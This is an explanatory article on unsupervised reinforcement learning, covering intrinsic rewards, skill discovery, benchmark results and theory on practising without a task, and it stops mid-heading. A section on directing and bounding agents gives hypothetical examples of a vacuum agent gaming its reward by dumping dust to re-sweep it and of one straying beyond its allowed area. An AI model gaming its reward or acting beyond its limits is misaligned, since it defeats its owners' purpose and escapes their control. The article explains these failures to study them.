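# Unsupervised reinforcement learning in open environments: general capability and control

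## What people supply to a learning agent, and what the proposal removes

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software by trial and error. The software acts, receives a number that measures how well it did, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that lead to higher numbers. In ordinary RL, people decide what the number measures. In unsupervised RL, nobody gives the agent a task, and it trains on signals that it computes from its own experience, such as how badly it predicted what happened next. Some researchers want to combine this with open environments, where new tasks keep arising instead of coming from a fixed list. They expect this to produce general capability, meaning competence at a wide range of tasks, including ones that nobody prepared the agent for. The strictest version of the proposal also removes human text, games and demonstrations.

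The best-funded attempt at the strict version is Ineffable Intelligence, a London company founded by David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind. Investors valued it at $5 billion in April 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). The approach attracts people but also worries them, because an agent trained without a task may be hard to direct toward one, and an agent in an open environment may be hard to keep within limits. Knowing what people put into a learning agent helps in judging both the hope and the worry.

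### Learning by trial and error

A robot vacuum cleaner in a flat illustrates the basic terms. The *agent* is the software that chooses the robot's movements. The *environment* is everything those choices affect, including the rooms, the furniture, the dust, and the robot's own wheels and battery. The *state* is the condition of the environment at one moment. The agent rarely has access to the whole state and instead receives an *observation*, in this case a camera image and a signal from the bumper. An *action* is one choice, such as driving forward or turning left. After each action the environment enters a new state, and the *reward function* turns what happened into a number, such as one point for each gram of dust picked up. The *policy* is the rule for choosing actions from observations. It is now usually a neural network, which is a very large formula with adjustable numbers. Researchers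 call the whole arrangement a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

The agent trains to increase the *return*, the sum of all the rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the vacuum stands at its dock. If it goes left into the hallway, it picks up 2 grams at once and the trip ends. If it goes right, it reaches the kitchen door and picks up nothing on the first move, then picks up 10 grams on the second. With γ = 0.9, going left returns 2 and going right returns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Going right is much better, but the agent cannot know this in advance.

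What solves the problem is a *value function*, an estimate of the return to expect from a state, or from taking a particular action in that state. After every move the agent corrects the estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next state − old estimate)

The step size α sets how far each correction moves an estimate. Here it is 0.5, and all estimates begin at zero. On the first trip to the right, the move to the kitchen door earns nothing and leads to a state with an estimate of zero, so the estimate for "right" stays at 0. Sweeping the kitchen then earns 10, and the estimate for sweeping there rises halfway, to 5. On the second trip, the move right still earns nothing, but it now leads to a state with an estimate of 5, so the estimate for "right" becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. That is already higher than the estimate for "left" can ever be. A policy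 that usually picks the action with the highest estimate will now usually turn right, and further trips move the estimate for "right" towards its true value of 9.

An agent that always took the best-looking action might try the hallway first, find 2 grams, and never learn about the kitchen, so designers build in some exploration. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for unsupervised RL on simulated robot bodies, adds random noise to every action during training. Its agents use the same kind of correction as the vacuum. One network (the critic) estimates values, and another (the actor) adjusts its actions towards those with high estimates.

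Some agents also learn a *world model*, which predicts what will happen after a given action. The vacuum's world model would be a network that predicts the view from the kitchen door after a right turn, and the 10 grams it would collect next. With it, the agent can compare routes without driving them. In their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL, give world models a large place in their plans because the agent can keep correcting its predictions for as long as it acts.

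An engineer could instead program the vacuum by hand to drive forward until the bumper closes, back up ten centimetres, turn ninety degrees and repeat. This works on the first day, and if the robot gets stuck under a chair, the engineer can find the line responsible and change it. The learning vacuum is useless on the first day and may need thousands of trips, most of them in a simulator to avoid damaging the owner's home. But nobody has to foresee obstacles like the chair. The engineer has to specify what counts as clean rather than how to clean, and a mistake in that specification doesn't show up as a line of bad code.

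### The five parts, and which of them can go

People can supply an agent with five things: a program for its behaviour, a reward, a list of tasks, an environment, and human data. (They also supply the learning algorithm, the network and the computers, but no current proposal removes those.)

In *Unsupervised RL Pretraining*, Chandra (2026) calls the reward notoriously hard to design well and easy to hack. Chandra adds that a robot that must do many things in the same house needs a new reward for each of them and, in the usual method, a new round of training. Rewards also differ in how much they depend on human opinion. A person can score a cleaning plan before the robot moves, or a sensor can weigh the dust afterwards. Silver and Sutton call the second sort of reward *grounded* because it measures consequences in the environment. They argue that judging plans in advance limits the agent,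 because it cannot discover a strategy that its human judges underrate. People still choose what to measure in both cases.

A task list is the set of things the agent practises, such as cleaning the kitchen, cleaning the hall and returning to the dock. The environment is the flat or its simulation, and whoever builds it decides what the agent can learn. For example, a vacuum can't learn to climb stairs in a home without any. Human data is any record of people doing or saying things, such as recordings of someone steering the vacuum by remote control or, for a language model, much of the text on the internet.

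Ordinary RL by definition removes only the behaviour program that people would otherwise write. Unsupervised RL also removes the reward, at least while the agent practises. Open-ended training tries to remove the task list and part of the environment's design by having software generate tasks and worlds. The strict proposal, in which the agent learns from experience alone, also removes human data.

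Whether an agent uses human data is largely independent of whether it has a reward or a fixed task. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, used no human data but had a reward and a fixed task. Conversely, Chandra's definition of unsupervised pre-training starts from recorded behaviour without reward labels and allows any source for the recordings, which could include clumsy human demonstrations. "Unsupervised" in this literature refers only to the reward, so the data may still come from people.

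The table marks what people supply to six kinds of system.

| System | Behaviour program | Reward | Task list | Environment | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | No | Yes: win, draw or loss | Yes: one game per training run | Yes: the rules of the game | No |
| Skill-discovery agent | No | Not during practice; yes for later tasks | Not during practice; yes afterwards | Yes: a body and simulated physics | No |
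| DeepMind's XLand agent | No | Yes: a rule that scores any generated goal | No: software generates the tasks | Partly: people write the generator | No |
| Language model with automatic graders | No | Yes: the grader | Yes: a set of problems | Yes: the program that checks answers | Yes |
| Language model that sets its own tasks | No | Yes: a checker, and a rule for rewarding useful tasks | Mostly no: people fix the types of task | Yes: for instance, a system that runs code | Yes |
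| Ineffable's "superlearner" (planned) | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No |

A skill-discovery agent learns a collection of distinct behaviours without a task, but people must supply a task and its reward when they want it to do something in particular. In the benchmark by Laskin and colleagues, an agent practises for up to 2 million steps on a reward that it computes itself, then gets 100,000 steps with an ordinary reward on one of twelve tasks, such as making a four-legged body jump. People chose the bodies, the physics and all twelve tasks, and they wrote the formula for the self-computed reward. They gave the agent no indication during practice that jumping matters.

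XLand is a simulated world in which software generates terrain and games for the agent to play. It is the clearest case of human work shifting to a different task instead of disappearing. People wrote the vocabulary from which the software assembles every goal, rather than a list of games, so the agent only plays games that this vocabulary can express.

In the two language-model rows, the last column matters most. An automatic grader checks a model's answer against a known result or runs its code against tests, so no person has to rate anything. Silver and Sutton cite work of this type by the Chinese company DeepSeek as a sign that learning from experience has begun to replace learning from people. But DeepSeek's model had already trained on an enormous amount of human writing before its first graded problem, as has any current language model that sets its own tasks. Their other example,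 the mathematics program AlphaProof, started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs written by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more, about a thousand for each human one. We can't tell from that ratio how well the program would have done with no human proofs, which we would need to know to judge the strict proposal.

The best evidence that human data can be unnecessary comes from Go. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, which announces their firm Sequoia's investment, write that AlphaGo Zero dropped human games entirely and that this raised the program's rating from about 3,700 to above 5,000. Dropping human games explains only part of that gain, because DeepMind also improved the network and the training method between the two programs. Go also provides a perfect simulator and a reward that nobody can dispute. Silver and Sutton themselves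 say that the agents of that period never got from closed problems with a single precise reward to the open-ended problems of the real world.

The superlearner's row has little detail because only a plan is available. In a Heidelberg talk covered by Physics World, Silver said he leaves out human knowledge because supplying it avoids the deepest question, which is how an AI can learn for itself to solve problems. Huang and Lin promise no pre-training and no imitation, only an agent that learns from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". Somebody has to build that world, and if they include puzzles in order of difficulty, or instruments that steer the agent towards physics, they put a good deal of human knowledge into the environment. The "No" in the last column would then overstate how much the agent found out alone.

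*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which Huang and Lin say guides the company, is less strict than the company's plan. In the paper, agents learn *predominantly* from experience, and users still supply goals and feedback. According to a footnote, experience and human data are not exact opposites, because a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience.

So a claim that an agent "taught itself" means little unless the reader knows which parts people still supplied. The later sections include this information for each result.

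### Directing and bounding

Removing the parts that people supply to a learning agent also removes ways to control it. People can control an agent by *directing* it, which means getting it to pursue the goal they intend, or by *bounding* it, which means keeping its actions, access and effects within limits whatever its goal.

The vacuum that earns a point per gram of dust could learn to empty its dustbin onto the carpet and sweep up the same dust all night. It would score very well while leaving the floor filthy. This is *specification gaming*, scoring well on the reward as written while defeating its purpose, and it is a failure of directing. Bounding still works, because the shut doors keep the robot in the living room, where the worst that can happen is a dirty carpet.

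Now suppose the owner fixes the reward so that it depends on how clean the floors are at the end of the day. One evening somebody leaves the front door ajar, and the robot crosses the landing and starts cleaning the neighbour's flat. Directing has succeeded, because the robot has the goal its owner intended, but bounding has failed, because it is working where it shouldn't be. A better measure of cleanliness would not have prevented this, just as a closed door would not have prevented the trick with the dustbin.

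In ordinary RL, people direct the agent mainly through the reward and limit it mainly through the environment. AlphaZero can only make legal moves on a board, so nobody needs a separate plan to contain it. Unsupervised practice removes the reward, so the intended goal has to be supplied later in some other way. An open environment weakens the limits, because designers who don't know what tasks will arise can't list in advance what the agent might touch. On direction, Silver and Sutton concede that an agent maximizing one signal doesn't seem steerable by a user, and they sketch a reward that adapts to the user. If someone asks for better fitness, for example, the reward combines heart rate, sleep and steps. Even if that works as they hope, it specifies what the agent tries to improve without limiting what it may do to improve it.

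## Rewards the agent computes for itself

An agent that practises without a task still needs a number after every action, because the correction rule that trained the vacuum cleaner requires one. In unsupervised RL, the agent computes this number by applying a formula to its own experience, and researchers call the result an *intrinsic reward*. People can reuse the same formula in many environments. Most published formulas reward surprise, coverage of many states, skills that an observer could tell apart, or influence over the future.

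A small world shows how the four differ. Four rooms stand in a row, and at every step the agent moves one room left or right, or stays. Rooms 1, 3 and 4 have plain walls, each room in a different colour. Room 2 has a screen, which shows one of 256 patterns at random at every step. The agent can't affect the screen, and the patterns are meaningless.

An event of probability p has −log₂ p bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit and any one of the 256 equally likely patterns has 8. The *entropy* of a quantity, written H, is its average surprise. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with heads on both sides has 0.

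### Surprise

The oldest of the four ideas pays the agent for what it fails to predict. A world model takes the current view and the agent's action and assigns a probability to every possible next view. The reward is the surprise at the view that actually comes:

reward = −log₂ p(next view | current view, action)

After each stretch of acting, the policy and the world model both train on what happened. The policy becomes more likely to choose actions that led to surprise, and the world model gets better at predicting those transitions. The reward therefore shrinks in familiar places and stays high in unfamiliar ones, which leads the agent to keep exploring.

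In the four rooms, an untrained world model might assign equal probability to all 259 possible views (three plain rooms and 256 patterns), so every view gives a reward of about 8.02 bits. After some training, the model correctly predicts where each move leads, and rooms 1, 3 and 4 give no reward. The screen in room 2 still gives 8 bits at every look, because no model can predict its pattern with better than a 1 in 256 chance. With a discount of γ = 0.9, an agent that keeps watching the screen has an expected return of 8 + 0.9 × 8 + … = 80. No other policy earns as much, so the agent stays in room 2 forever. More training doesn't help, because it only removes the competing rewards.

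Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991 and wrote about the problem with random environments the same year, according to the history in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). His remedy was to reward improvement in the predictions instead of their errors. The screen would then give a total reward of about 0.02 bits over training, compared with 8.02 for each plain room.

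Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran the broadest early test of surprise as the only reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, they trained agents on prediction error in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two robot simulations, a game of Pong with curious agents on both sides, and two 3D mazes. They also withheld the signal that a game has ended, because it can reveal the goal. In Breakout, for example, rewarding an agent with one point for every step it stays alive is enough to produce a high score.

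The agents' world model predicted a compact summary of the next picture, since predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. Some agents used a summary from a network with fixed random weights. Others used one from a network that learned to infer which action had led from one picture to the next, so the summary tended to keep whatever the agent could affect. Agents with the action-based summary collected more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games, compared with 70% for agents with the random summary. Random play is a low bar, but the agents trained without any information about points. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that learned from 2,048 copies of the game at once reached 11 levels. In Pong, the rallies eventually got so long that the emulator broke down.

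Burda and colleagues offer an explanation that limits what can be concluded from this. Game designers put new things on the way to a high score. In Breakout, each brick that disappears leaves a less familiar arrangement, and losing returns the player to a start that the world model predicts easily. So the researchers had removed the reward but kept environments that other people had designed to satisfy curiosity. Curiosity can do worse than random play where the score has little to do with novelty or the agent explores badly, as in Atlantis and Ice Hockey.

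The same team then tested the noisy TV in a maze with nine rooms and a single reward of 1 in the room furthest from the start. Agents that trained only on that reward never found it, while agents that also received a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. When the team added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, although after long enough some agents still reached the goal consistently. The action-based summary can't ignore a screen that the agent's own actions change, though it should in principle ignore one that flickers by itself, like the one in room 2, because that pattern carries no information about what the agent did.

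### Surprise without the noise

Schmidhuber's remedy is hard to run at scale, because it requires measuring how much each new observation improves the model. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a cheaper one. They gave the agent a prediction problem whose answer is never random:

reward = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Here x is the current view, f is a neural network with fixed random weights, and f̂ is a second network trained to copy f on the views the agent has seen. The output of f is meaningless but always the same for the same view, so a large error mostly means that the agent has seen few views like this one. To check this, the team trained a copying network on images of handwritten zeros mixed with a varying number of images of one other digit. The more images of the other digit it had trained on, the smaller its error on new images of it.

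In the four rooms, each pattern recurs about once every 256 observations, so f̂ eventually learns the output for all of them. The reward fades in every room, though more slowly in room 2.

The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game full of deadly obstacles in which rewards can lie hundreds of steps apart. The table gives average final scores on this game and five others that are hard to explore. Unlike the agents in the curiosity study, all of these agents also trained on the game's own score.

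| Game | Game score only | With a surprise bonus | With random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The score of 400 resulted from an unintended "noisy TV" problem. The emulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent near a doorway couldn't predict which room it would be in next. The surprise bonus rewarded this unpredictability, so the agent kept moving back and forth between two rooms.

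Random network distillation also worked without the game score. The agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms in the first level, and one found 21. With the score, the best agent often found 22 rooms but only occasionally finished the level. To finish, an agent has to open two locked doors at the end, which means saving keys it could use sooner on easier doors. Burda and colleagues conclude that the bonus is enough for short-term choices, like whether to touch an object, but not for planning over long stretches of play. They also noticed that agents which had collected every point they could reliably get began to stay near danger, jumping back and forth over a moving skull. They suggest this happens because dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, and the bonus rewards rare states.

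### Coverage

Random network distillation estimates how unfamiliar a view is. Coverage methods measure this directly, by counting or by some substitute for counting. The simplest version pays

reward = 1/√n(s)

where n(s) is the number of times that the agent has visited state s. Count bonuses go back at least to work by Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman in 2008, which Burda and colleagues cite. A related objective is the entropy of the visited states, H(S), which is highest when the agent spends equal time in all of them.

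Exact counts are useless for camera images, because hardly any image occurs twice. Marc Bellemare and colleagues got round this in 2016 with pseudo-counts, which they derived from a model of how common similar images are, and their agent found 15 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. Later methods turn each view into a short list of numbers and compare it with earlier ones:

reward = average of log(distance to each of the k nearest earlier views)

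After every batch of experience, the program looks up each view's neighbours in the agent's memory, gives more reward to views that are far from all their neighbours, and updates the policy with ordinary RL.

The agent's behavior in the four rooms depends on how the designer summarizes views into states. If the agent counts rooms, it divides its time evenly and reaches the maximum entropy of 2 bits. If it counts views, each of the 256 patterns on the screen in room 2 is a separate state. After 25,600 looks at the screen, each pattern has a count of about 100 and still earns a reward of 0.1, the same as room 1 after only 100 visits. The agent therefore spends about 256 of every 259 steps in front of the screen. Maximizing the entropy of views also favors the screen, because equal time in all four rooms gives 4 bits and staying in room 2 gives 8.

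Coverage also has a weakness that doesn't involve randomness, because an agent can reach a practically endless supply of new joint angles without moving its simulated robot anywhere. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) compared several coverage and surprise methods on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose state consists of 29 numbers. The methods produced mostly chaotic movement and didn't fully explore the ground around the robot.

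### Skills that an observer can tell apart

Surprise and coverage usually train a single policy. Skill discovery trains a repertoire. The policy receives a code z as an extra input and keeps it for the whole episode, and a *skill* is the policy's behaviour under one code. The objective is the *mutual information* between the states that the agent visits, S, and the code, Z:

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

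H(Z|S) is the uncertainty that remains about the code after an observer has seen the state. Suppose there are four equally likely codes, so H(Z) is 2 bits, and each code takes the agent to a different room. Seeing the agent's room then reveals the code, so H(Z|S) is 0 and the mutual information is 2 bits, the most that four codes allow.

The form H(S) − H(S|Z) shows why the screen doesn't trap the agent here. Over the four final states, the room contributes 2 bits of entropy, and the pattern contributes 8 bits in the quarter of cases where the agent is in room 2, so H(S) is 4. Knowing the code doesn't make the pattern more predictable, so H(S|Z) is a quarter of 8, or 2. The difference is still 2 bits, because the noise adds equally to both terms and cancels. If all four skills led the agent to the screen, the mutual information would be 8 − 8 = 0. The surprise formula has no second term to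 subtract, so it counts all of the screen's randomness.

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, turned this objective into a practical method, DIAYN. At the start of each episode the program draws a code at random and the agent acts on it. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state and estimates which code is in use. The agent's reward is

reward = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

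where q(z|s) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the true code and p(z) is the chance of drawing it. The discriminator then trains on the states it has seen, the policy trains on the reward, and the cycle repeats.

At first, in the four rooms, the discriminator assigns each code a probability of 1/4 everywhere, and every reward is −2 + 2 = 0. Suppose skill 3 happens to wander into room 4 more often than the others. After training on these visits, the discriminator gives code 3 a probability of 0.4 in that room and each other code 0.2. Skill 3 now earns about 0.68 bits in room 4, and the others lose about 0.32 there. Skill 3 therefore goes to room 4 more often and the other skills go less often, which raises the discriminator's probability for code 3 further, until skill 3 earns the full 2 bits there. The same change improves both networks' objectives, so training avoids much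 of the instability that arises when two networks compete.

DIAYN built on Variational Intrinsic Control, which Karol Gregor and colleagues proposed in 2016. That method learned how often to draw each code, and in the comparison by Eysenbach and colleagues it soon drew only a handful, because only the codes it drew often got enough training to improve. DIAYN instead draws all codes with equal probability. It also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable. This should push the skills apart, since random steps near states that another skill visits make the two harder for the discriminator to distinguish. On simulated bodies, DIAYN produced skills for running, hopping, doing backflips and falling over, and some of its skills happened to solve standard tasks.

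### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced *empowerment* in 2005 to measure how much an agent can influence what it will later observe:

empowerment at s = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

Here Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions, Sₜ₊ₙ is the state after the last of them, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over such sequences. If the environment is deterministic, this equals the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in n steps. The simplest training loop computes this number for each state the agent enters, uses it as the reward, and updates the policy, so that the agent moves towards states where it has many options.

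The table gives the empowerment of each room in bits. The screen adds nothing to a room's empowerment, because no sequence of actions makes any pattern more likely than the others.

| Steps ahead | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 2 | 2 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When the agent looks one or two steps ahead, it prefers the middle rooms. With three steps, it can reach every room from anywhere, so all four rooms score 2 bits and the reward favors none of them. The designer therefore has to choose a horizon that suits the world.

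Empowerment is also hard to compute over many steps. An agent with three actions has 27 possible action sequences over three steps and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ over a hundred, so larger problems need a learned approximation, such as the one Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende published in 2015. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that DIAYN can be read as maximising the empowerment of an agent whose available actions are its skills.

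Noise doesn't distract an agent with either objective, but both objectives reward control over useless things as much as control over useful ones. If the agent could choose the pattern on the screen, room 2 would be worth just over 8 bits at a horizon of one step, and an empowerment agent would stay there changing the pattern. DIAYN with 256 codes could fail in the same way, by assigning one pattern to each code and never leaving the room.

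### The benchmark of 2021

By 2021 researchers had published many such methods, but had tested them on different tasks and with different underlying learning algorithms. The Unsupervised RL Benchmark of Laskin and colleagues compares eight of them using the same learning algorithm, so that only the intrinsic reward changes, and sorts them into three categories. *Knowledge-based* methods, such as random network distillation, reward the agent for surprise. *Data-based* methods reward it for visiting a wide range of states. *Competence-based* methods, such as DIAYN, learn skills.

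The benchmark uses a two-legged walker, a four-legged body and a robot arm, with four tasks for each. After practising without a task, every agent trains briefly on a task's ordinary reward. A score of 100% means matching an agent that trained on that reward for 2 million steps, twenty times as long. The best methods scored 40% to 70%. No skill-based method had the best average on any of the twelve tasks, and the skill-based group did worse than the surprise and coverage groups. When the agents received exact joint positions instead of camera images, a network with no practice was competitive with most of the eight methods. In 9 of 18 comparisons, longer practice brought no improvement or made the result worse, which Laskin and colleagues consider perhaps the biggest drawback of the approach.

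Skill-based methods did badly after DIAYN's promising start partly because the earlier environments had supplied some of the task. *CIC* (Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested DIAYN on two versions of a one-legged hopping robot. In one, as in the environments DIAYN's designers had used, the episode ends when the robot loses its balance, and DIAYN scored higher than a surprise method. In the other, every episode lasts 1,000 steps whatever happens, and DIAYN scored almost nothing. A constant reward of 1 per step beat DIAYN in the version that ends with a fall. With that reward, a robot that falls early collects less, so ending the episode at a fall had already built a good part of the hopping task into the environment.

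They attribute the rest to DIAYN's objective, H(Z) − H(Z|S), which ensures that the codes vary but doesn't directly require varied behaviour. Varied codes would mean varied behaviour if there were as many codes as behaviours, but DIAYN and its relatives use far fewer. Their own method, Contrastive Intrinsic Control, therefore maximises H(S) − H(S|Z), whose first term directly measures the variety of states. It estimates H(S) from nearest neighbours and uses codes of 64 continuous numbers, where comparable methods had handled about ten.

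Contrastive Intrinsic Control scored 79% above the next-best skill-based method on the benchmark and 18% above the next-best method of any kind. The team also tested four versions of its reward. The best version rewarded only H(S) and had an average score of 0.78. Adding the discriminator's reward, the term most like DIAYN's, lowered the average to 0.62. For this reason, *Behavior Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) classifies the method as a coverage method. The skill codes still mattered because a network learned to match them with changes of state, and the agent measured its distances in that network's summary. In a test on one task, the agent's performance collapsed without the summary. These results support rewarding coverage, measured with a good summary, more than they support rewarding skills.

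### Why skills settle for trivial differences

Suppose the agent in the four rooms also has a lamp with four brightness settings, and can switch to any setting in one step. Four skills that stay in room 1 and differ only in the lamp setting are worth 2 bits, the same as four skills that go to four different rooms. The lamp skills have an advantage, because the discriminator can recognise them after one step, while a skill on its way to room 4 earns little as it passes through rooms that belong to other skills. With sixteen codes, the agent would have to use both the lamp and the rooms to make every skill distinguishable. But a robot can take far more distinguishable poses than there are codes in practice, so its skills can all be small variations on standing still or lying on the floor.

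Eysenbach and colleagues knew that a slight difference is enough to tell two skills apart, so they added the randomness term to keep skills from differing only slightly. Park and colleagues attribute the problem to mutual information itself, which depends on whether an observer can tell two sets of states apart, not on how far apart the sets are. Their method, METRA, replaces mutual information with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.

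METRA measures how far apart two states are by the smallest number of steps that it takes to get from one to the other. This works for camera images, where differences between pixels reveal little about how far a robot has travelled. In practice a network φ places every state at a point in a small space, the code z is a direction in that space, and the agent earns

reward = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, where ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1 for any two states one step apart

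The agent therefore gets a reward at each step for moving in the direction of the code, and over an episode these rewards add up to the distance between the start and the end along that direction. The training loop draws a code, runs the policy, and adjusts φ to increase the reward, with a penalty when φ places neighbouring states too far apart. It then trains the policy.

The constraint rules out the lamp. Any brightness is one step from any other, so φ can't place two settings more than 1 apart, however different they look. Rooms 1 and 4 are three steps apart, so φ can place them at 0 and 3. Two skills with codes +1 and −1, one for each direction, can earn at most 1 between them if they differ only in the lamp, but they can earn 3 if they differ in the room. A screen the agent controls is no better than the lamp, since all its patterns also lie one step apart.

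Park and colleagues tested METRA against 11 earlier methods on five simulated bodies and scenes. Only METRA learned varied ways of moving around for a four-legged body and a humanoid from camera images alone, without any reward. However, they gave these two bodies a coloured floor so that the agent could work out its location from the image, and they judged success largely by how much ground the agent covered. They name several limits, including that METRA's distance is the same in both directions, which is wrong for a cliff, and that they didn't test the method on other kinds of environment, such as Atari games.

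Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, dispute the explanation but not the results. METRA's training applies a single penalty across all pairs of neighbouring states, so the constraint holds only on average. They trained it on Ant for 20 million steps and found that the average squared distance between neighbouring states was 0.9884, close to 1, with individual values spread around it. Some neighbouring states can therefore be further apart than the constraint allows as long as others are closer together, so the argument against the lamp is weaker in practice than in theory.

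Zheng and colleagues argue that METRA still maximises mutual information, plus a bonus for exploring. The bonus arises because the policy's reward leaves out a term that the full mutual information formula subtracts. They used this reading to build a simpler method, contrastive successor features, which roughly matched METRA on most of six tasks. When they restored the missing term, so that the agent maximised mutual information alone, it failed to discover skills. Both teams therefore agree that telling skills apart isn't enough by itself, but they disagree about what METRA adds. Zheng and colleagues also concede that it is unclear how their method would perform in worlds with randomness, hidden information and many objects.

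By June 2025, a skill-based method was ahead on the 2021 benchmark. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) reports that a method called SD3 scores 77.37% on the same twelve tasks, averaged over the middle half of the runs, when the agents receive exact joint positions. SD3 beats the other skill-based methods in the comparison and clearly beats the methods that only explore. It also uses an exploration incentive from the surprise family, so it isn't a pure skill method. It remains more than 20 points short of an agent that trains on the task's own reward for 2 million steps.

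## From practice without a task to performance on a task

Suppose the agent in the four rooms has finished practising and must now stand in room 4. It can use its practice in three ways. In *fine-tuning*, the agent trains further on the new task's reward, as in the 2021 benchmark. In *choosing among skills*, the agent tries each of its skills on the task, and a program keeps the one that scores highest. In *zero-shot* use, a person states the reward and a short calculation turns it into a policy, without any trials. Each method leaves less to learn after the task is set than the one before it, so the practice has to cover more.

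### The price of preparing for every reward

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much more. In their setting the agent first collects episodes without any reward. Then it receives a reward function, which may be as awkward as an opponent can make it, and has to compute a good policy from its records without making another move. The question is how many episodes it needs to get within ε of the best possible return. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, the answers are

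one reward, known in advance: about S × A × H² / ε²

every possible reward: at least about S² × A × H² / ε²

In a world with 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, where a shortfall of 0.2 on a return of at most 10 is acceptable, the formulas give 1 million episodes for one known reward and 100 million for all rewards. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms, so only their ratio, which equals the number of states S, means much. On these figures, training from scratch for each of five rewards takes far fewer episodes than practice without a reward, which takes fewer only beyond about a hundred rewards, when its records have been reused enough times. The bound for Jin and colleagues' algorithm is above the minimum because it grows with H⁵ instead of H².

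For each state and time step, the algorithm temporarily gives the agent a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and uses ordinary RL to learn a policy for getting there. The agent then follows a mixture of these policies, and the algorithm counts how often each action in each state led to each next state. Once it is given a reward function, it plans in a model of the environment estimated from these counts. It can neglect states that no policy reaches with more than a tiny probability, because they hardly affect any policy's return.

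The extra factor is there because the agent has to know more about each action when the reward is unknown. Suppose an action leads at random to any of 100 rooms. An agent that knows the reward needs only one number, the average reward that follows the action, but an agent that doesn't know it needs the probability of each room, because a later reward could favour any combination of them.

The penalty isn't universal. Jin and colleagues left open whether it applies when the agent has a single fixed reward that it can't see during practice. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows that the two problems are about equally hard in worlds where transitions and rewards are linear in a fixed set of features.

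### What a set of diverse skills leaves out

Jin's agent keeps records, whereas a skill-discovery agent keeps a set of behaviours that an observer could tell apart. One might hope that this set includes the right behaviour for any task.

A small example shows why the best policy for a task usually isn't among the learned skills. An agent starts each episode in a random one of ten rooms and sets the lamp there to on or off, after which nothing changes. It has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic policies, and each is the best policy for some reward, such as a point for turning the lamp on in odd-numbered rooms and off in even-numbered ones. But an observer who sees one room and its lamp gets at most 1 bit of information about the skill code, and two skills, "always on" and "always off", already supply that bit. Learning the other 1,022 policies therefore can't increase the mutual information. On the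 odd-and-even task, each of the two learned skills earns the point in only half of the episodes on average.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are the shares of time it spends in each state. These points form a solid with flat faces, and for any reward that depends only on the state, at least one corner is a best policy. Skills that maximise mutual information always lie at corners, so each is the best policy for some reward. But barring coincidences like the symmetry of the lamps, there are at most as many distinct skills as states, while there can be up to A^S corners, where A is the number of actions and S the number of states. With 10 states and 3 actions, that is at most 10 skills and up to 59,049 corners. Once the limit on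 skills is reached, adding more codes only produces duplicates.

In their other, more favourable theorem, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the average behaviour of the skills is the best possible starting point when an opponent picks the reward afterwards. In the lamp world, the average of the two skills leaves every lamp on half the time and is equally far from all 1,024 policies. They judge a starting point by the reward that the agent still misses after adapting, plus the distance between its distribution over states before and after. They also assume that the agent can shift this distribution directly. Real agents can't, because they adjust network weights and have to explore to find out what the adjustment did. Eysenbach and colleagues themselves call their model of learning somewhat unrealistic.

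If the theorems carry over to real agents, then skills are worth more as a place to start training than as a menu.

### From a reward to a code, and from the code to a policy

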